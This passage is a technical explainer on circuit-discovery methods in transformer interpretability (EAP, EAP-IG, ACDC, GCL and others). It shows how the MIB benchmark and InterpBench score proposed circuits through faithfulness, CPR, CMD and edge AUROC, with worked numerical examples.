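EAP uses only g, so it omits this term. The approximation requires a smooth metric, so it does not apply directly to max(a, b), which has a kink where a = b. EAP's score at the kink depends on which slope the software assigns there. The definition of I still works, as the table shows. The smooth function a + b − ab can illustrate the second-order term, since it equals max(a, b) whenever each value is 0 or 1. Its slopes with respect to a and b are 1 − b and 1 − a, which are both 0 on the original input, so EAP misses both edges, as exact patching does. The mixed second derivative is −1 and both changes are −1, so the formula gives the exact interaction, (−1) × (−1) × (−1)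 = −1.

EAP-IG-inputs does find these edges. If a and b both rise from 0 to 1 as the input moves from the counterfactual to the original, the slopes at five steps are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so each edge scores their average, 0.4. The score approaches 0.5 with more steps. The activations version would give the same scores if it moved a and b together, but would score each edge 0 if it moved one while the other stayed at 1.

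Still, a list of scores cannot show that the edges are redundant. Each edge would also score 0.5 with the metric 0.5a + 0.5b, where each contributes half of the total and neither can replace the other. Tan and colleagues make the same point about EAP-IG in general. It can account for curvature, but it divides the effect among individual edges without identifying which pairs interact. Listing the interactions separately would take a lot of computation, since GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges. Tan and colleagues use this limitation of EAP-IG to motivate their graph neural network, which takes neighbouring edges into account when scoring each edge.

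Edges can also interact without entering the same component. If one edge is downstream of another, patching the later one may overwrite the effect of patching the earlier one. The formula for a shared input does not cover this case.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit with n edges is to take the n with the highest scores. The result may not connect the input to the output. Consider a small graph with two routes:

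| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → A | 0.2 |
| A → output | 0.9 |
| Input → B | 0.8 |
| B → output | 0.1 |

The two highest-scoring edges, A → output and input → B, do not connect. Greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far. It picks A → output, then compares input → A with B → output and picks input → A, which completes a path from input to output. But it can add a high-scoring edge only after it has added a path from that edge to the output, so it passes over input → B as long as B → output has a low score.

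Mueller and colleagues took the top n edges for every method except IFR. IFR's shares add up to 1 at every component, so a share of 0.5 at one component is not comparable with 0.5 at another, and only greedy search worked well for IFR. Tan and colleagues instead used validation data to choose between top-n selection and greedy search for each method.

Researchers must also decide how to treat negative scores. In the IOI task, Syed and colleagues found that edges from the name movers mostly help the right answer, while edges from the "negative name movers" mostly hurt it. Ranking by absolute value includes the harmful edges, which ranking by the signed score leaves out.

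Suppose three edges have effects of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.3 that add together, so the full model scores 0.5, and a circuit can include only two of them. Ranking the edges by signed value selects 0.9 and 0.3, giving a circuit that scores 1.2, well above the full model. Ranking them by absolute value selects 0.9 and −0.7, giving a circuit that scores 0.2, which is closer to the full model. Mueller and colleagues use the signed ranking for CPR, which measures how well a circuit performs, and the absolute ranking for CMD, which measures how closely it matches the full model. The same edge scores can therefore produce different circuits for the two metrics.

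## How a proposed circuit is scored

Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to contain known circuits, so a proposed circuit can be checked against the known one edge by edge. In ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown, only the proposed circuit's behaviour can be tested. A circuit can score well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### With an answer key

Suppose a graph has ten edges, four of which belong to the planted circuit. A method scores every edge, and when we sort them from highest to lowest score, the four true edges rank 1, 2, 4 and 7. The table shows how precision, recall and the false positive rate change as the proposed circuit takes in more edges from the top of the list. Precision is the share of selected edges that are true. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true edges that are selected. The false positive rate is the share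 of the other six edges that are selected.

| Edges selected | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the edge AUROC. Each of the six wrong edges adds a strip one sixth wide, whose height is the recall when the method reaches that edge. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83.

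We get the same number by counting pairs. Four true edges and six others make 24 pairs, and the true edge ranks higher in 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20 of them. The edge AUROC is the probability that a random true edge outranks a random other edge, so guessing scores about 0.5.

This calculation needs a full ranking. Suppose a method returned only the circuits with three and seven edges. Joining those two points to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.79 instead of 0.83, even though the method has made no new mistake. The choice of thresholds can therefore change how methods rank.

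Edge AUROC can also be high when the circuit a method finds is useless. In a graph of 1,000 edges with ten true ones, a method might rank ten wrong edges first and the ten true edges next. Each true edge then outranks 980 of the 990 wrong edges, so the AUROC is about 0.99. But a researcher looking for a ten-edge circuit would take the top ten edges, none of which is true, so precision and recall are both 0. In a large graph with a small circuit, precision at a realistic circuit size is the more demanding test.

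None of these measures accounts for what an edge does, either. If the planted circuit is a chain of ten edges, losing one breaks it, but recall falls only to 0.9. *PAHQ* (2025) cites a finding from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that shows the same problem in language models. Circuits that shared 90% of their nodes with a hand-found circuit sometimes preserved only 51% of the model's performance, and sometimes none, because the missing 10% included something essential.

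### Without an answer key

Faithfulness measures performance directly. For a circuit C in a full model N, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give MIB's formula as

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

Here m(C) is the model's score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is its score with everything ablated. MIB measures m as a logit difference, the logit of the right answer to the original input minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual input. It takes ablation values from the counterfactual input.

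With every edge ablated, the model receives only counterfactual values, so it outputs the counterfactual answer and m is usually negative. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 1.5 then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. A circuit with m = 0 favors neither answer on average but has a faithfulness of 0.5. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.4 has m = −0.6, so it still favors the wrong answer on average, although "40% faithful" suggests better performance.

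The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, but scores can fall outside this range. A circuit that keeps only components that make the right answer less likely can score below 0, and one that leaves such components out can score above 1. Mueller and colleagues added their planted model because the scores lack clear bounds.

Averaging can also hide errors, because opposite errors can cancel. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over all prompts before dividing. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other, this method gives the circuit a perfect faithfulness of 1, although it reproduces the model's score on neither prompt.

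Some papers use "faithfulness" for something other than this ratio. Makou and colleagues use it for the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, where 0 is best and there is no upper limit. They measure performance separately, as the circuit's accuracy and the probability it gives the correct token. They also compare each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets, which is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass. *PAHQ* measures faithfulness with both the edge AUROC and a metric based on the circuit's behaviour. Faithfulness scores from two papers may therefore measure different things.

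### CPR and CMD

A ranking of edges yields circuits of any size, and a circuit's faithfulness depends on its size. MIB therefore measures the faithfulness of a series of circuits, from nearly empty to complete, and summarizes the resulting curve.

It does so in two ways because researchers want circuits for two purposes. Some want the components that help the model do the task well. Others want the smallest subgraph that behaves as the model does, mistakes included. The organizers' call for submissions, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), says that earlier evaluations often mixed these goals up. (BlackboxNLP is a workshop on interpreting language models, which ran a competition on MIB in 2025.) If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the two summaries are

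CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Under CMD, faithfulness values of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally bad. *Query Circuits* (2025) scores a single circuit by clipping and reversing the same distance, so that higher is better.

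MIB evaluates circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so its smallest circuit has about 32, its 1% circuit about 325 and its 50% circuit more than 16,000.

To compare methods that select components or neurons with methods that select edges, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = sum over edges (u, v) in C of [ neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u ]

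If a circuit keeps a quarter of a component's neurons, MIB counts a quarter of that component's outgoing edges. It then divides the total edge count by the number of possible edges.

Under this rule, early components count as more edges than later ones. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges if we count the query, key and value inputs of later heads separately, while a head in the last layer has two. Keeping the whole first-layer head uses 1.26% of the graph, which exceeds the limit for the 1% circuit. At the smallest circuit size, only about 60 of the 768 neurons in that head's output fit within the limit. If the head matters through only one edge, a method that selects edges can add just that edge, while a method that selects heads must add all 409. It is reasonable to penalize a circuit for including connections the task doesn't need, but this puts methods that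 select nodes at a disadvantage.

To estimate the areas from ten points, MIB uses the trapezoidal rule. It joins neighbouring points with straight lines and multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the heights at its ends. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 1 at the ten sizes:

| Share of edges | Width | Faithfulness at the two ends | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
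|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2% | 0.001 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.2–0.5% | 0.003 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.5–1% | 0.005 | 0, 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 1–2% | 0.01 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 2–5% | 0.03 | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.0285 | 0.0045 |
| 5–10% | 0.05 | 1.1, 1.2 | 0.0575 | 0.0075 |
| 10–20% | 0.1 | 1.2, 1.1 | 0.115 | 0.015 |
| 20–50% | 0.3 | 1.1, 1 | 0.315 | 0.015 |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
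| Total | 0.999 | | 1.023 | 0.054 |

So CPR is about 1.02 and CMD about 0.05. Because the axis starts at 0.1%, the widths add up to 0.999, and a method with perfect circuits at every size would get a CPR of 0.999. The rule overstates CMD a little between 2% and 5%, where the curve crosses 1, because it averages the distances at the two ends even though the distance falls to zero between them. *Query Circuits* points out that evaluating more sizes would make the estimate more precise.

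### Small circuits hardly count

Half of the axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and less than a hundredth of it lies at or below 1%. In the example, the method's circuits are useless at the three smallest sizes, yet the intervals up to 1% add only 0.008 to CMD. The mild overshoot between 5% and 50% adds 0.0375, more than two thirds of the total.

Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit of 32 edges in GPT-2 Small, and its larger circuits are perfect too. A second method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 until they reach 325 edges and are perfect from there on. A researcher trying to understand the circuit would greatly prefer the first method, because a person can study 32 edges but would struggle with 325. The methods' CMD scores would be 0 and 0.0065, or 0.00 and 0.01 when rounded to the two decimal places that Arad and colleagues publish.

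Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to the linear axis because it gives circuit sizes between 1% and 2% the same weight as sizes between 50% and 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They show two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. One rises early, and the other rises late and overshoots. CPR ranks the late curve higher, as expected, and so does CMD, even though CMD penalizes the overshoot.

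Their alternative, the circuit recognition score (CRS), measures the area with circuit size on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis, circuits below 1% would cover a third of MIB's range of sizes, and those above 50% would cover a tenth. This better matches what people mean by finding a small circuit. It also makes the score depend on where the axis starts, since starting at 0.01% would give tiny circuits even more weight. No weighting of sizes is neutral, but MIB's linear axis gives most of the weight to circuits too large to be of interest.

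### What a circuit scores when it doesn't work

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%, and only the complete model has a faithfulness of 1. CPR is then 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. CMD is 0.499 for sizes up to 50% plus 0.25 for larger sizes, or about 0.75.

The 0.25 in CPR comes entirely from the straight line between the last two points, at 50% and 100%. MIB has no measurements between them, so the score includes a steady improvement that may not exist. A CPR near 0.25 therefore means that a method has found nothing useful.

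Arad and colleagues report CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75 for MIB's random baseline on the language models, so circuits built from random edges barely work even with half the graph in place. This makes the baseline easy to beat, since any method whose circuits recover the behaviour by about 20% of the edges will beat it by a wide margin.

### Scores above 1

In the previous section's example with three edges, the full model scored 0.5 and the circuit without the harmful edge scored 1.2. If an empty circuit scores 0, the faithfulness of the circuit without the harmful edge is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. A method's CPR also rises above 1 if it leaves out harmful components over a wide range of circuit sizes.

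In practice, CPR can go far above 1. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report a CPR of 5.62 for their EAP-IG baseline on IOI in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits' advantage over the empty circuit is more than five times the full model's. They clearly contain components that favour the right answer, but they poorly describe how Gemma-2 processes the sentence.

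The same circuits cannot also have a good CMD. Since |1 − f| is never smaller than f − 1, CMD is at least about CPR − 1, which here would be 4.6. Nikankin and colleagues report a CMD of 0.066 for the baseline on the same task, but that score comes from a different series of circuits, because they use a signed ranking for CPR and an absolute ranking for CMD.

The signed ranking relies on the signs being right. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small on IOI and 6.5% of those in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions received both positive and negative scores. The absolute ranking can pick so many harmful edges that the circuit performs worse than the model. Reserving part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores cut CMD on the validation set from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 Small, but made it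 worse on three of the other five combinations of model and task.

The edge scores came from EAP-IG in both cases, so a difference in CMD can come entirely from the selection step. CPR and CMD measure the performance of the whole procedure, from scoring edges to building the circuit, and a leaderboard entry doesn't show which part is responsible for a good score.

### Whether the model needs the circuit

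Both metrics measure what a circuit can do on its own, not how much the intact model depends on it. For example, if the metric is max(a, b), as in the previous section, a circuit that contains only the first edge has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating that edge in the intact model leaves max(a, b) unchanged.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a measure they call kill, which ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running:

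kill(C) = [ m(N) − m(N with C ablated) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

Their experiments patch attention heads, so m(∅) is the score with every head patched. Kill is 1 if ablating the circuit lowers the score as much as patching every head, and 0 for the one-edge circuit above. Makou and colleagues also test whether a circuit is necessary, but they measure accuracy, which should be close to zero when a necessary circuit is removed.

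A circuit can pass this test just because it includes a head that every task relies on, since removing it ruins them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also compute a net score, which is the kill score on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average damage to the other tasks. They count an improvement on another task as 0 so that it cannot offset damage elsewhere. For example, if ablating an IOI circuit gives kill scores of 0.9 on IOI and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 on four other tasks, the average damage is 0.15 and the net score is 0.75. MIB does not measure the kill score or the net score.

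### Tasks, models and counterfactual pairs

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them, IOI and arithmetic, at length. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, synthetic multiple-choice questions and ARC, because nobody had studied them at length. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts two numbers with up to two digits each, such as 13 and 25. Each synthetic multiple-choice prompt contains a fact, such as that a box is brown, followed by a question about the box's colour and four colours labelled A to D. Since the answer is in the prompt, the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to find the right option and give its letter. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of real science questions at grade-school level, also with four options. It has an easy and a challenging part, which MIB scores separately because models' accuracy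 on them differs so much.

The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. MIB scores a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. One benefit is that the denominator in the faithfulness formula does not get too close to 0. An error of 0.1 in a circuit's score changes faithfulness by less than 0.02 when the gap between the full model and the empty circuit is 6, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.2.

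| Task | Models scored | Training | Validation | Each test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | All four | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | Llama-3.1 | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 | 1,119 | 299 | 586 |

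Because of the threshold, GPT-2 Small appears only on IOI, and Llama-3.1 is the only model that appears on every task. A fifth model, the small transformer with a planted IOI circuit, has its own column for edge AUROC.

In all the language models, the graph's nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that these are coarser units than the individual neurons in its own circuits. A good CMD shows that a method has found the right heads and blocks, but it doesn't explain the computation inside them.

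MIB pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual so that every team removes the same information. For the question about the brown box, the counterfactual could keep the box brown but move "brown" from option D to option A. A component that only records the colour of the box then has the same value in both runs, so ablating it changes nothing and a circuit can leave it out without losing faithfulness. Components that connect the colour to a letter do change, so the circuit needs them. If the counterfactual instead makes the box white and leaves the options in place, the component that records the colour becomes essential. The two pairs define different tasks, although both are called "multiple choice", so a comparison of methods is fair only if they all use the same pairs.

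### Test sets and the leaderboard

Researchers find their circuits on the training data and tune their methods on the validation data. Each task has two test sets of equal size. Researchers can check their progress on the public one, while the organizers keep the other private and use it for the leaderboard. For IOI, the sentences in the private set use names and objects that do not occur in the public training and test sets.

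CPR scores from the public and private test sets are not interchangeable. On IOI in Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.45 for their method on the public test set, while Arad and colleagues list the team's submission at 3.01 on the private set. The team's CPR was also lower on the private set for each of the other five combinations of model and task it had tested publicly. However, CMD on Gemma-2 improved from 0.076 to 0.04, so overfitting to the public data may not explain the lower CPR. Perhaps the circuits overshot less on the private sentences.

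The multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in each test set, and the published tables give no error bars, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

To enter the leaderboard, a team uploads a folder for each combination of task and model. The folder can contain a single file with an importance score for every node or edge, which the organizers use to build a circuit at each size from the highest-scoring components. Or it can contain nine files that mark each edge as in or out, one for each size from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. The 100% circuit needs no file because it is the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition. Submitting finished circuits lets teams enter methods that don't rank edges, or use their own selection step instead of the standard one.

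The 2025 competition accepted entries that covered only some of the tasks, as long as they included at least two models. Each team could submit twice a week. Without this limit, a team could submit many variants and keep the one that happened to do best on the private set. Arad and colleagues say the leaderboard remains open after the competition.

To combine scores across tasks and models, the leaderboard passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out for large values, and then takes the average. In a plain average, one CPR score above 5 could outweigh several failures. For example, suppose the sigmoid is the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and one method has CPR scores of 5.6 and 0.5 on two tasks, while another scores 2 on both. The first method has the higher plain average, 3.05 compared with 2. After the sigmoid, its scores become 0.996 and 0.622,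 which average 0.81, while the second method has 0.88 on both tasks and ranks higher.

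## How methods ranked on planted circuits

Three published tests score localization methods against planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. Mueller and colleagues scored more methods on their one planted IOI model. Tan and colleagues reran the five InterpBench methods on a different set of 16 models and added two of their own. ACDC and EAP-IG ranked near the top in both tests on InterpBench models. The order below them changes from test to test, and plain EAP's rank changes the most.

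### Five methods on the InterpBench models

The five methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that masks nodes (node SP) and one that masks edges (edge SP). Gupta and colleagues scored each method on every model by edge AUROC.

The methods used different metrics. ACDC and both versions of SP used KL divergence for tasks with categorical outputs and L2 distance for tasks with numerical ones, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The comparison therefore reflects the metric as well as the method, and the choice of metric had already made a large difference in the tests on hand-found circuits.

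Node SP is also at a disadvantage because it selects nodes rather than edges. Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected whenever node SP kept the nodes at both ends. Suppose the planted circuit is a chain from the input through three components to the output, in a graph of 100 edges. The chain has four edges, but its five nodes form ten pairs, and in a transformer every pair may be connected. If all ten are, node SP returns six wrong edges along with the four true ones even when it selects exactly the right nodes, and its AUROC for that circuit is 0.97 instead of 1.

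The table compares every pair of methods, with the better one listed first. The effect size is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the second's on another randomly chosen model, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues call values above 0.71 large and values between 0.56 and 0.64 small.

| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
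|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| Edge SP over EAP | 0.89 | 0.00003 |
| Node SP over EAP | 0.84 | 0.0002 |
| ACDC over node SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG over node SP | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Edge SP over node SP | 0.65 | 0.016 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP-IG over edge SP | 0.51 | 0.31 |

EAP is clearly the worst of the five methods on planted circuits. ACDC is clearly better than node SP, whereas the comparison on hand-found circuits did not settle which was better. The other three are hard to rank against each other.

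The paper is inconsistent about edge SP. Its conclusion describes ACDC as "substantially better" than both versions of SP, but its results section calls edge SP "a close third" behind ACDC and EAP-IG. The effect size for ACDC over edge SP is 0.541, which is below the paper's threshold for a small effect. It is also slightly lower than the 0.555 for ACDC over EAP-IG, a method the paper calls as good as ACDC.

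Part of the confusion seems to come from the statistical test. Gupta and colleagues name the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two methods' scores as unrelated samples. With 16 scores on each side and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 rather than the published 0.028. The published values fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test better, which compares two methods model by model. With 16 models, the smallest p-value the signed-rank test can produce is 2/2¹⁶, or 0.000031, which is the value reported for edge SP against EAP.

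If so, ACDC beat edge SP fairly consistently, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between models. The evidence for this slight lead is weak. With ten comparisons, a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the p-value of 0.028 is above that. The p-value of 0.099 for EAP-IG does not show that it and ACDC perform equally well, since 16 models are too few to rule out a small difference.

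The overall order did not hold on one model, Case 33, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even. Every method except EAP outscored ACDC on it. Gupta and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The circuit in this model probably has only one component, and with so few true edges, a single misranked edge can sharply lower a score. If a circuit has two edges and a method ranks one first and the other last, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

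Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the compiled Tracr networks. On all but five tasks, its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled networks as on the trained ones, so testing a method only on compiled networks would probably overstate how well it works.

### The single planted model in MIB

The model that Mueller and colleagues trained contains the simplified IOI circuit, and they scored each method's edges against it:

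| Method | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, with different types of ablation | 0.73–0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Plain EAP scores fairly well in this table, and higher than EAP-IG-inputs with every ablation. On the InterpBench models, EAP-IG beat EAP by a wide margin. The two results may not conflict, because the InterpBench experiments may have used a different version of EAP-IG, and the activations version ranks first in this table.

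This column comes from one network, so small gaps mean little. The network has 1,108 edges, counted the same way as for GPT-2 Small. If 20 of them belonged to the circuit, the AUROC of a random ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.065. Neither a random baseline of 0.44 nor the gap between 0.71 and 0.74 would then be surprising. The answer key is also rather coarse, because each step of the planted algorithm occupies a whole layer. If the key includes every head in those layers, it may include heads that do nothing.

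Exact edge patching's score of 0.28 is strange, since this method measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. But a small sample adds noise, which should pull a score towards 0.5 rather than well below it. The method ranked the true edge below the other one in 72% of pairs. Reversing its ranking would give a score of about 0.72, slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs, and reversing the ranking from node attribution patching would give about 0.70. Both methods therefore seem to have picked up information about the circuit but ranked it in the wrong direction, at least on this model.

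### Training a network to recognize circuits

All the methods so far start afresh on each model. Tan and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn to recognize circuit edges from models with known circuits, then find them in new models. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a graph neural network, which updates its description of each item in a graph using the descriptions of the item's neighbours.

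GCL begins by running the transformer on an original input and its counterfactual, followed by one backward pass. For each edge, it collects six vectors:

- the sending component's output on each of the two inputs
- what that output adds to the receiving component's input, again on each of the two inputs
- the gradient at the receiving component, and the same gradient translated back into the sender's coordinates

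GCL's inputs include everything EAP uses, so GCL could learn to reproduce and correct EAP's scores. Its input vectors differ in length between transformers, so a learned module converts them all to a common length.

The main version of GCL then builds a directed line graph, in which each node represents an edge of the transformer's graph. Two nodes are linked if information can flow through one edge and then the other. For example, A → B is linked to B → C. If D → B also exists, it is linked to B → C too, so A → B and D → B are two steps apart. Linked nodes exchange information in rounds of message passing, and after two rounds the score for A → B can take D → B into account. This matters when one edge can substitute for another, a relationship that separate edge scores cannot express.

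Finally, GCL combines the results over token positions and input pairs into one score per edge. During training, it compares these scores with the answer key and gives extra weight to the true edges when they are the minority. Once trained, it needs about as many passes through a new transformer as EAP does, plus one run of the graph network.

The second new method adapts PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues published in 2020 to explain the predictions of graph neural networks. Here, a small network takes the weights that connect two components as input and outputs a score for the edge between them. The method uses these scores to sample a random mask, and each masked edge carries its counterfactual value while the transformer runs. Training adjusts the small network so that the masked transformer gives the same output as the intact one.

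PGExplainer is similar to edge SP, but it uses one small network to set the dials for all edges instead of learning each dial separately. As a result, edges with similar weights tend to get similar scores. PGExplainer has to be trained again for each transformer, but this training doesn't require an answer key. Tan and colleagues did use answer keys to choose its settings, but only from models outside the test set.

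### The rerun on 16 held-out models

A method that learns from answer keys could memorize them, and InterpBench contains many models that are near-copies of each other. Tan and colleagues therefore grouped models whose programs or circuits matched under any of five checks and kept each group on one side of the train-test split. They used 25 models for training and for choosing settings, and held out 16 for the test, of which 15 came from InterpBench and one they had trained themselves.

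The split is demanding. The 25 training models fall into only seven groups, so GCL was trained on few distinct kinds of circuit. The test graphs are also larger, with up to 1,520 edges compared with 262 in training, and the largest test circuit has 66 edges compared with 27 in training.

Tan and colleagues tried 46 configurations of GCL and used cross-validation on the 25 training models to choose one. For the main comparison, they calculated AUROC from circuits at MIB's ten sizes. On the held-out models, the chosen configuration had a median AUROC of 0.946, and the middle half of its scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980. PGExplainer had a median of 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both of these new methods, while ACDC and EAP scored slightly lower than GCL.

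To test whether the graph helped, Tan and colleagues removed all the links, so that GCL evaluated each edge using only its own six vectors. The median fell by 0.020 to 0.926. The standard deviation of each median across five training runs was about 0.014, so the drop suggests that the graph helped but doesn't settle it.

Results were mixed in the other configurations. Four architectures used the directed line graph with the same treatment of query, key and value inputs. Message passing raised the median by 0.020 for two, made no difference for the third, and lowered it from 0.918 to 0.903 for the fourth. When the same architectures worked on the original graph, linking every component to every other scored within 0.005 of using the true connections for three of the four. Some of the benefit may therefore come from letting edges exchange information, whether or not the links follow the transformer's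 structure.

Cross-validation also predicted held-out performance imperfectly. The chosen configuration had a mean AUROC of 0.942 in cross-validation but 0.903 on the held-out models, and another configuration fell from 0.931 to 0.796. A configuration that cross-validation did not select had the highest held-out median, 0.962. Tan and colleagues were right not to report that one as their result, since they would have been using the test models to select it.

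In what appears to be an earlier version of the work, Tan and colleagues reported a median of 0.902 for the best of 14 configurations on 16 InterpBench models, close to the published median of 0.910 for EAP-IG. In the rerun, EAP-IG's median was above 0.950. The choice of test models and evaluation procedure can therefore change a method's score by more than the gaps between the leading methods, so scores from the two runs should not be compared.

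GCL needs known circuits for training, and so far all of them come from small networks derived from Tracr programs, a limitation that the held-out test cannot reveal. Unlike ordinary language models, these networks have no normalization layers, so GCL's calculation of what one component adds to another's input is exact for them but only approximate for networks with normalization. GCL may also have learned what Tracr circuits tend to look like. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting and leave language models to future work.

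### Ten sizes or every threshold

Tan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with finer ROC curves. For methods that score every edge, they added a point to the curve at each distinct score instead of using ten fixed sizes. ACDC and SP contributed one point for each of the 16 settings in their sweeps. The order changed:

| Method | Median edge AUROC | Mean edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
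| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Edge SP | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.819 |

ACDC now ranks first, and PGExplainer falls from just above GCL to well below it. Cross-validation selected a different GCL configuration for this test, and removing message passing from GCL reduced performance by 0.087, compared with 0.020 before.

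Ten circuit sizes are too few to describe a ranking well, especially in small graphs. The median held-out graph has 262 edges, so MIB's two smallest sizes, 0.1% and 0.2% of edges, allow less than one edge. At sizes up to 0.5%, the median precision and recall are 0 for every method except node SP. Most of the curve therefore depends on a few points and the straight lines between them.

Drawing straight lines between the points can inflate a method's AUROC. Suppose 18 of the 262 edges are true, and a method ranks 17 of them first and the last one at the bottom. The missing edge ranks below all 244 wrong ones, so the AUROC from the full ranking is 17/18, or 0.944. With ten circuit sizes, the curve rises in a straight line from the 50% circuit to the full graph, as though the method were gradually finding the missing edge, and the AUROC is 0.955.

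Fixed size limits can also leave good circuits off the curve. Suppose ACDC's sweep produces a circuit of 16 edges, 15 of them true, and a circuit of 25 edges that contains all 18 true ones. The 5% limit allows 13 edges, so neither circuit fits. The 10% limit allows 26, so both fit. If the evaluation takes the largest circuit that fits, the 16-edge circuit never appears on the curve. If the sweep produces no other circuits smaller than the full graph, the AUROC is 0.986 without the 16-edge circuit and 0.996 with it.

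Effects of about 0.01 are large enough to swap the ranks of GCL and PGExplainer, which were 0.004 apart, but too small to explain all of PGExplainer's drop from 0.950 to 0.887. Some of the rest may come from the step that builds circuits from scores. This is possible because with ten sizes Tan and colleagues could choose greedy search, whereas a plain threshold uses the scores as they are.

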